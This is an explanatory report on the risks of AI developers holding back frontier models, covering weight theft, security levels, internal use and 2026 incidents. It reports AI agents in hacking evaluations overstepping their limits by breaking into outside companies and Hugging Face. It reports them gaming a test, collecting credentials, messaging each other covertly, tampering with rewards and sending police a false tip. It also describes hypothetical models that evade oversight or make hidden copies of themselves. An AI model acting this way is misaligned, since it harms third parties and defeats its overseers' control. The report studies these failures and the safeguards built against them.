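In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published tests that come close to showing what a thief could do with OpenAI's best models. The institute ran the tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built for hacking exercises. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security controls than an earlier one, and its designers had not planted a way in. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and warned that the results do not reflect public use for that reason. A stolen copy would be expected to lack those safeguards too.

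Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported the results.

| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he had expected the range to last much longer.

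Some conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A thief would also have to find suitable hardware and remove any remaining refusals. But a thief with enough hardware could run many copies against many targets, and would need only some of the attacks to succeed.

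The institute ran this test on an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before the launch. OpenAI was therefore storing a model that could break into a well-secured network before any customer could use it, as any developer does while holding back a model of this kind.

Someone who had stolen GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, would have failed at this task every time. A company's weights can become a much more attractive target within one generation, while its physical and network security stays the same.

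### How much security developers have

RAND's five security levels have become the usual way to describe protection for model weights. Each level specifies the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | What the level involves |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Outsiders using common methods, but not insiders | Standard good practice everywhere, with the weights in a few monitored places |
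| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Far fewer ways to reach the weights, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Protection built into hardware, including caps on outgoing data, and four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection, and eight layers |

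RAND based the scale partly on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Companies rarely rate themselves on this scale. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and others much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which exists to promote SL5 but also works with the companies' own security engineers, so the estimate deserves some weight.

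Anthropic has aimed for roughly SL3. Its policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered attacks by criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It covered state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques, so it excluded a government specifically seeking Claude's weights. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework recommended levels from about SL2 to SL4, with the highest for models that largely replace human AI researchers.

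Anthropic's aim had changed little by 2026. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, the company hoped to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but said it could not guarantee any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* says that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and that some developers have made no public security commitments.

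According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest risks to protect them from theft. The accompanying Code of Practice emphasises preventing unauthorised copying until the provider publishes the model or securely deletes it, so a provider that holds a model back is not exempt.

### Why the strongest security takes years

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. Their draft concentrates on measures that a company must plan years in advance and, they warn, cannot add on short notice.

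One such measure is to house the weights in facilities that block electronic eavesdropping. Under the draft, the weights are kept there in enclaves, isolated systems that run only approved software. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves have to be made on encrypted physical media. Developers who spread a training run across several sites might have to change how they train or stop splitting runs between sites.

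Secure chips take even longer to develop. A chip in an SL5 system would protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the computer around it. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do not fully do this, because they rely on the computer's main processor for some of the protection. Manufacturers need years to develop new security features, so an AI developer has to ask for them while the chips are still being designed. It is also unclear whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help.

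The task force wants a company that has done this groundwork to be able to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. Even that could take longer than the holds on Mythos Preview and Astra combined. A company without the groundwork would need years, and access to the finished model would shorten only part of that. The model might greatly speed up writing and checking security software, but a secure building would still have to be built and the chips manufactured.

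Security below SL5 is quicker to improve, and some improvements need only a determined company. Anthropic tried this in 2026.

### Anthropic's hardening effort

In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. This took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most teams had done so by early summer.

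The engineers reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data. They set the computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. They also retired old infrastructure and improved monitoring of the machines. These measures are sensible and, by RAND's standards, fairly basic. A leading developer still had to take them in 2026, which suggests that a lot of routine work can pile up at a company growing this fast.

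If Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, the company started its security effort about six weeks late. Weights that it considered attractive to well-resourced attackers would then have existed for at least that long before the effort began, and for about four months before most teams finished. Anthropic had introduced its SL3-like standard in May 2025, but it still needed an emergency programme that ran during the hold and possibly after it.

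Security measures added during a hold protect the weights only from then on. If a thief copied the weights in March, blocking outgoing traffic in May would not undo the theft.

#### Isolated networks

Anthropic had also started a more ambitious "moonshot" project to prototype a research environment with extreme security, including a network cut off from the outside world. It planned to finish the first phase by 15 May, but on 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September because it wanted the staff for general security hardening. It also reported that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

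By October, Anthropic had made some progress. It had built prototype environments, run work in them to see how much they would reduce productivity, and looked into the systems that would take longest to change. It had listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into use. It planned to start running models in isolated environments soon but gave no date. The prototypes did not include matching physical security, which is one of the slowest parts of SL5 to build. A second project produced a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. This helps detect tampering but wouldn't stop anyone from copying the weights.

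The main security goal on the roadmap is now to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic has not published the full list, partly to avoid helping attackers. It also writes in the roadmap that its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the deadline for this one is up to six months later. The goal also falls well short of what the SL5 Task Force has in mind for a company whose models can do AI research on their own.

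### What intruders have reached so far

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it treats leaks separately. RAND counted one or perhaps two irreversible leaks of leading models by mid-2024, citing reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Neither model had abilities like Astra's.

Two breaches at Anthropic in 2026 did not involve a copy of the weights. In one, outsiders were able to use the Mythos model through a third-party environment. Such access can be dangerous while it lasts, but a developer can end it by closing the route, which it cannot do with a stolen copy.

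The other was an intrusion by Cathedral, a security startup. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. They reached salary records, internal messages, and some customers' contact and account details. AiSeek's news summary, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), adds meeting notes and job offers. Anthropic said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral exaggerated the danger and broke the rules for outside security testers.

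The Cathedral case gives reasons for both optimism and pessimism. The intruders did not get the weights, which is what should happen if a company keeps the weights separate from its ordinary office software. But the intrusion came months after most teams had finished the hardening effort, and the intruders were a startup's AI agents rather than a foreign intelligence service. Internal messages and staff records are also useful to someone planning a second attack, since they can show who has access to what and how to impersonate those people.

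Thieves can also take the methods behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways of stealing them. Some methods can be learned from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Thiergart mentioned a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. A thief who has only the methods still has to pay for training, so getting a dangerous model this way takes longer than stealing the weights. Theft of methods is also harder to prevent, and keeping the model from customers has no effect on it.

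### The risk over a long hold

Nobody knows how likely a theft is in any given month. To see what the length of a hold does, suppose the chance is 2 per cent a month, an invented figure, and that the months are independent. The chance of at least one theft over n months is then

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

This gives a 7.8 per cent chance of theft over 4 months and 21.5 per cent over 12. In practice the monthly chance would vary, falling as defences improved and rising as attackers got better hacking models.

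The absence of publicly known thefts wouldn't rule out a figure of this size. Suppose five companies had each kept valuable weights for two years, or 120 company-months. At 2 per cent a month, the chance that none of them lost any weights would be 0.98¹²⁰, or about 9 per cent. At 1 per cent a month, it would be about 30 per cent. A record without thefts would therefore be some evidence against the 2 per cent figure but hardly any against the 1 per cent figure. Even this assumes that every theft becomes public, and the most capable thieves would have good reason to keep theirs secret.

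### Whether a held model is harder to steal

A defender of holds could reply, with some justification, that a held model is safer from theft than a released one because there are fewer ways to reach it. RAND notes that customers expect a model to be available online at all times, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. A developer that serves millions of people also has to run copies on many machines, sometimes in other companies' data centres. A model with no outside users could be kept in one guarded building.

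A held model could also have a much tighter cap on outgoing data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the weights take up 2 terabytes and customers of a released model receive 200 gigabytes of answers a day. The cap must allow that much, so a thief who hijacked the whole allowance could take the weights in 10 days. If a held model's internal users needed only 1 gigabyte a day, a cap at that level would make the same theft take 2,000 days, or more than five years. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such caps work without getting in the way of legitimate use.

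Companies use the models they are holding back, which makes the weights harder to protect. A customer only exchanges text with a model, but researchers who train it further or study its internal workings need systems with direct access to the weights. Those systems are more useful to a thief than a customer's account. According to Thiergart, some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops in 2025.

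The best evidence on this point is Anthropic's explanation of its hardening effort, which gave three reasons why the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences in April, when Mythos Preview was not on general release. The model had become a worthwhile target for well-resourced attackers, staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the old access controls couldn't handle, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly. None of these depends on public access. Anthropic's hold was therefore not the kind the reply describes, which a company could choose but which would greatly hinder its own research.

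Even so, releasing a model does not protect its weights, which remain on the developer's machines. A fair comparison has to include what happens after release and the option of training later. The table compares three plans over the same 12 months. In the first column of results, the assumed monthly chance of theft is 2 per cent whether or not the model is public. In the second, that chance is halved while the model is held, to reflect the defender's reply.

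| Plan | Chance of theft, 2% a month throughout | Chance of theft, 1% a month while held |
|---|---|---|
| Train now, hold for 12 months | 21.5% | 11.4% |
| Train now, hold for 4 months, then release | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| Prepare for 8 months, then train and hold for 4 | 7.8% | 3.9% |

If the defender is right, a longer hold reduces the risk of theft compared with an earlier release. But preparing before training reduces it much more under either assumption, because no weights exist to steal for the first eight months. The weights will still exist after the year ends, so the third plan only postpones part of the risk. Postponing it helps if the developer uses those eight months to improve its security. METR wants protection in place before training for much the same reason.

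Anthropic has done something like this at least once, when it delayed pretraining, as its spokesperson told Mills. That delay meant giving up more in some ways than holding back Mythos Preview did, because a company's staff can use a held model for coding and research, whereas a company that postpones pretraining has no new model to use.

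## Use of the held model inside the company

A company that holds back a finished model usually keeps using it. Anthropic wrote in an April 2026 risk update that it was heavily using Mythos Preview, then closed to the public, for coding, data generation and agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps with software tools. Earlier, OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). But GPT-4 mostly answered questions, while a 2026 model can work on a task for more than a day without anyone stepping in.

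A held model may write and review code, run experiments, produce training data for later models and take tests. Some tests measure how well it can hack. For these, the company usually turns off the classifiers and often weakens the model's refusals to find out what the underlying model can do. The model therefore uses its most dangerous abilities with the fewest safeguards in place.

### Privileged access and privileged application

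In a paper for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, Stix and colleagues use the term "privileged access" for the ability to use a system before outsiders can. The whole company may have this access, possibly including contractors, or it may be limited to a few teams or the leadership. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but also the number who know what it can do and could object. Other AI systems may also have access, and could even be the only users.

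Privileged application means insiders' use of the held model. In its most limited use, the model answers an employee's questions. It can also take over part of someone's work, or act as a virtual colleague that makes its own decisions about a project. In the extreme case, copies of the model replace entire teams.

The model's permissions matter as much as its abilities. A customer can give a public model access to their own files and accounts, but an internal model may be able to read the developer's code and research, write the code that trains its successor, and run that code on the company's computing clusters. Without firm limits, it might be able to change its own weights or the systems that monitor it. Engineers can review the code it writes, but Stix and colleagues expect that models may soon write code faster than people can check it.

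They also expected companies to protect internal models less well. The risk of losing customers or reputation is a weaker incentive to protect a model used in-house than one that is sold. Safeguards can make a model less useful, which gives staff a reason to do without them. Researchers sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones.

In 2025, the paper presented much of this as conjecture because companies published little about internal use. The 2026 disclosures confirmed that companies ran very capable models with fewer safeguards than their public products had, but provide much less evidence about the paper's more extreme scenarios, in which people or the models themselves seize power.

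### Misuse by staff

An employee with access to a helpful-only model doesn't need a jailbreak to misuse it. Stix and colleagues mention that a rogue employee might use the model directly for harm, exploit the next generation of models for personal ends, or tamper with a training run so that later models stay loyal to that employee.

Insiders can interfere with even an ordinary product. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before every conversation. According to reports that an engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI seemingly confirmed, the system prompt of its model Grok 3 at one point included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Members of the public can notice a model's odd answers and complain, but not when only a few insiders can use the model.

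The paper's main scenario for misuse inside the company begins with an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to its next model. They may start with legitimate work and gradually turn the model to their own purposes, such as producing propaganda or planning a seizure of political power. They could use copies of the model in place of the many human helpers a conspiracy usually needs, any of whom might refuse or talk. Outsiders might also miss the growth in the company's abilities if it came from better software, because it would not require unusual hardware purchases.

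None of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed between July and October 2026 involved deliberate misuse by staff. But both companies were investigating their models' behaviour rather than their employees', so this is weak evidence that staff misuse is rare. Monitoring every use of a model would probably catch a careless employee. It would be less effective against executives with the authority to switch off the monitoring, which is why Stix and colleagues want an oversight board and information shared with government agencies.

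### Unintended actions by the model

The evidence is much stronger for harm that no employee intended. Most of the incidents below happened while companies were testing how well their models could hack.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Release status | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Unreleased version | Broke into third parties' systems |
| April to July | Claude Opus 4.7 | Pre-release testing | Took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records at a real company |
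| April to July | Claude Mythos 5 | Pre-release testing | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database |
| April to July | Anthropic's internal research model | Unreleased | Broke into one company's application |
| July | OpenAI's Internal Model 1 | Unreleased, never meant for release | Broke into Hugging Face and one of OpenAI's own research clusters |
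| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Copied private Hugging Face data into a public dataset |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Public | Sent police a false tip about an unsolved killing |

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the damage in July to an internal research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) had said earlier that it never intended to release this prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing*, 2026), also took part, but Astra did not.

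The trouble began on 12 May, during training, when an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal service, although the agents were supposed to work separately. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant it was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

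The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. The security team closed some routes and rebuilt the affected service, and OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. By 8 July the agents were again using the internet and exchanging messages. Over the next few days they got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and then into Hugging Face. At Hugging Face they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of at least one, obtained some private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Between 13 and 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

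On 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access, another alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July. It found no effect on its products or its customers' data, but the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

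The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation they had been given. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Many agents kept going after they had found an answer that would have passed, because they wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had found it. The intrusion did not improve their scores.

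Some agents strayed even further: they stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that systems with very different goals will tend to seek resources and access because these help with almost any goal. Other agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. The agents discussed their plans quite openly in their chains of thought, so the incident is not a clear case of what Stix and colleagues call scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend.

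Customers used the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, but the company's internal evaluations ran without these safeguards. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the safeguards could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

#### The Claude incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking evaluations. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). They happened during testing before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An outside partner had built the test environments, and a mistake had left them connected to the internet. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access.

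The four runs with Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. The model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data, and it kept attacking after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. The package ran on 15 systems, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security companies that scan new software. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran parts of that transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

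The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. A small test could easily miss a failure this rare, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of evaluations should expect to see it. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed the intrusion.

On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is fairly reassuring about how often such incidents happen, although Anthropic relied on one of its own models for much of the review.

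Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it attacked was simulated. By September it thought that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it carry on. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

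Instructions helped, but not reliably. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when researchers inserted a reminder of the limits of the exercise immediately before a harmful step, but 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A company therefore can't rely on one clear instruction at the start of a task that lasts many hours. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, so these incidents were narrower than the one at OpenAI.

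Outside testing caused similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had counted 19 unauthorised actions in its hacking tests. Two were by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by Anthropic models, mostly Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

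#### Government websites

The October disclosure covered behaviour in more ordinary settings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or payment, or got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered the cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and found minimal real-world impact. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

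The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from an assignment unrelated to hacking. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of those pages was evidently the police department's site for unsolved killings. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

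Haiku 4.5 is a small model that Anthropic had already released in 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also public. The harm from internal use therefore depends heavily on what a company lets a model do and how closely it monitors the model, as well as on how capable the model is. Holding back a release doesn't change any of these factors, and OpenAI's research prototype had no release to postpone.

### Flaws passed on to successors

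Stopping a task can end a mistake made during internal use, but a flaw that enters a training run can persist in the finished model and in later models that developers use it to build.

OpenAI found signs of this in a training run that contributed to its research prototype. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. OpenAI thinks rewarding such behaviour may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in its hacking evaluations. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during the run.

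In an experiment described in August, Anthropic tested whether bad training tasks can make a model broadly reckless. Researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real training environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that bad training tasks can have this effect, but it does not establish how much they contributed to the July incidents, and Anthropic thinks other causes were also at work.

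By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. It also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning from the monitors that read it. Automated checks had flagged some of the bad environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

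These flaws came from faulty training tasks and ordinary software errors. There is no public evidence from these incidents that a held model deliberately corrupted its successor, but Stix and colleagues worry that this could happen. In their example, a company tells a model to improve AI research, and the model cuts the cost of training to a third. The company rewards the model with more computing power and freedom. The model then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. If it gets better results by quietly avoiding these obstacles, training may reinforce the avoidance. A model with enough access could eventually alter its training, sabotage safety research or make hidden copies of itself.

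This chain of events requires several things to go wrong, including a failure to notice any of it for a long time. The agents at OpenAI went unstopped for weeks because people who saw parts of what they were doing didn't recognise the danger, not because the agents hid well.

A held model that speeds up research also leaves less time to catch such flaws. Stix and colleagues assume that the efficiency of AI algorithms normally improves by a factor of 3 each year, and that AI researchers could raise this to 9. The time t needed for a normal year's progress is then

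9ᵗ = 3, so t = 0.5 years.

This doubles the rate of progress, because a factor of 9 is what two normal years would give. They describe it as a tripling, but that would give a factor of 27 a year and compress a year's progress into four months. At double speed, a four-month hold would contain eight months of normal progress. By the time the company finished the safeguards for the held model, it could already have a successor that needed stronger ones.

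### What the companies paused and built

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and cut off researchers' access to it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, but its later system card for Astra says it imposed strict controls afterward to fix weaknesses the incident had exposed.

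OpenAI extended its isolation and monitoring during the Astra hold. It also wrote clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop or restart a run. These rules were probably as important as the technical work, since people had received warnings in May and June. OpenAI also began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents without the authority to give them.

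Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It then built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests into stronger isolation. It asked outside testers to keep their environments off the internet by default, verify this before each evaluation and confirm that each task has a solution. The evaluations were running again by 31 August.

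Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a similar classifier for them. This version needed extra care because a model that gets a lower reward when a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* noted that Anthropic had previously argued there was no immediate need to pause if its safety measures were followed.

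Anthropic's security effort that spring had improved the monitoring of internal coding agents, but the company said the effort "missed" evaluations. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic had also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in response to the October cases.

All these protections came after the exposure they were meant to guard against. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wanted the next pause to come "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". Internal use begins before a hold on release, so its safeguards, like weight security, need a head start at least as long as their lead time (a ≥ L). The lead time appears to have been short in this case. Anthropic had its first classifier working within 39 days of stopping its evaluations, and OpenAI only had to extend its existing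 monitoring to the evaluations.

According to OpenAI, the monitoring it had in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how well the July monitors would have done, because OpenAI had since studied the incident and knew what to look for. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, and the classifiers on the public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

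### Holding back internal use as well

A defender of waiting can answer that a company should hold the model back from its own staff too. OpenAI's treatment of its research prototype shows that this is possible. A model that nobody runs can't send false tips or break into anything, although someone could still steal its weights.

Barring staff from running the held model also hinders safety work. Much of the case for waiting is that safeguards are easier to design when there is a finished model to test them on. If the company can't run the model, it can't find out whether the model is dangerous enough to need the safeguards, or whether attackers can get past them. Investigating the incidents also required running the models. Anthropic put Mythos 5 and two newer models through simulated repeats of the Mythos 5 incident, and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per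 cent of them, against about 30 per cent for the newer models.

The models also help build the protections. Since developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its models to search for weaknesses in its own isolated environments. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models. During its slowdown, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, so that work could resume before other research. This makes a pause less disruptive to safety research, but the researchers still have to wait until those environments exist.

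Stronger isolation can make tests less informative. In Anthropic's repeats, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so Anthropic was unsure how far the results applied to the real world. Testing on the live internet would reduce that uncertainty, but it could also harm real people. Stronger isolation is easy to defend for most hacking tests, but it leaves the company knowing less about how the model will behave after release.

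Admitting the model to internal use in stages is more practical. Stix and colleagues could not tell in 2025 whether companies did this. In September 2026, OpenAI described in Astra's system card how it had applied its framework's requirement for internal safeguards. Astra models had to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, and OpenAI could block them if they failed. OpenAI then restricted their use for a period before letting a wider group of staff run them as coding agents. These steps were in addition to the encryption, access limits and monitoring that OpenAI had introduced during the Astra hold.

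These conditions are close to what METR asked for in 2025, and they helped with the public release. OpenAI based the misbehaviour monitoring for Astra's customers on what it had learned in-house, which would have been difficult under a complete ban on internal use. But the section on internal deployment gives neither the length of the restricted period nor the results that would have kept a model out of use, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the conditions were.

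The conditions also leave some risk. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff gave Astra twice as much of the same kind of work, the expected number of warnings would be about the same as for GPT-5.6 Sol on the original workload.

An evaluation before internal use also comes too late to prevent some of the danger. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May, while the company was still training its research models. A developer that wants to avoid this has to secure the training environment before the run begins, when there is no finished model to hold back.

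## Rivals and open-weight models that reach the same capability

A developer can guard its weights and restrict its own staff, but it cannot control what other companies release. If another model with the same dangerous ability becomes available, people who would have misused the withheld model can use that one instead, so the delay prevents less harm.

Suppose N people would misuse the held model if its developer released it without safeguards, and a share r of them can get equally good help elsewhere. The hold then stops

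N(1 − r)

people. Take N = 100, an invented figure. If the only equivalent is a closed model whose safeguards defeat nine attackers in ten, r is 0.1 and the hold still stops 90 people. If the equivalent is an open-weight model, r is close to 1 and the hold stops hardly anyone. The maker of a closed model can also ban attackers or tighten its safeguards later. So the usable window W normally closes when an open-weight model catches up. A closed rival closes it earlier only if its safeguards are poor.

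### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this delay in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (Zhipu AI) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. For each, AISI looked for the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two release dates.

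The main test consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and working out how a program functions without its source code. Eighteen suit a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

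The institute also ran the models on simulated company networks. The best known, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI's headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag combines the short tasks with GLM-5.2's result on the networks. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

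The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the makers' advertised prices, although the institute ran the open models through other providers. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who asked again when V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

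AISI describes several limits of its study. It did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It tested models on far fewer networks than short tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence. The networks had no defenders. A model that stalls on a network may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. The study covers only hacking, so a developer holding back a model because of its knowledge of biology can't assume that open models will lag by the same amount in that field. AISI also does not treat the lag as a prediction of how soon open models will repeat the jump that closed models made in April 2026.

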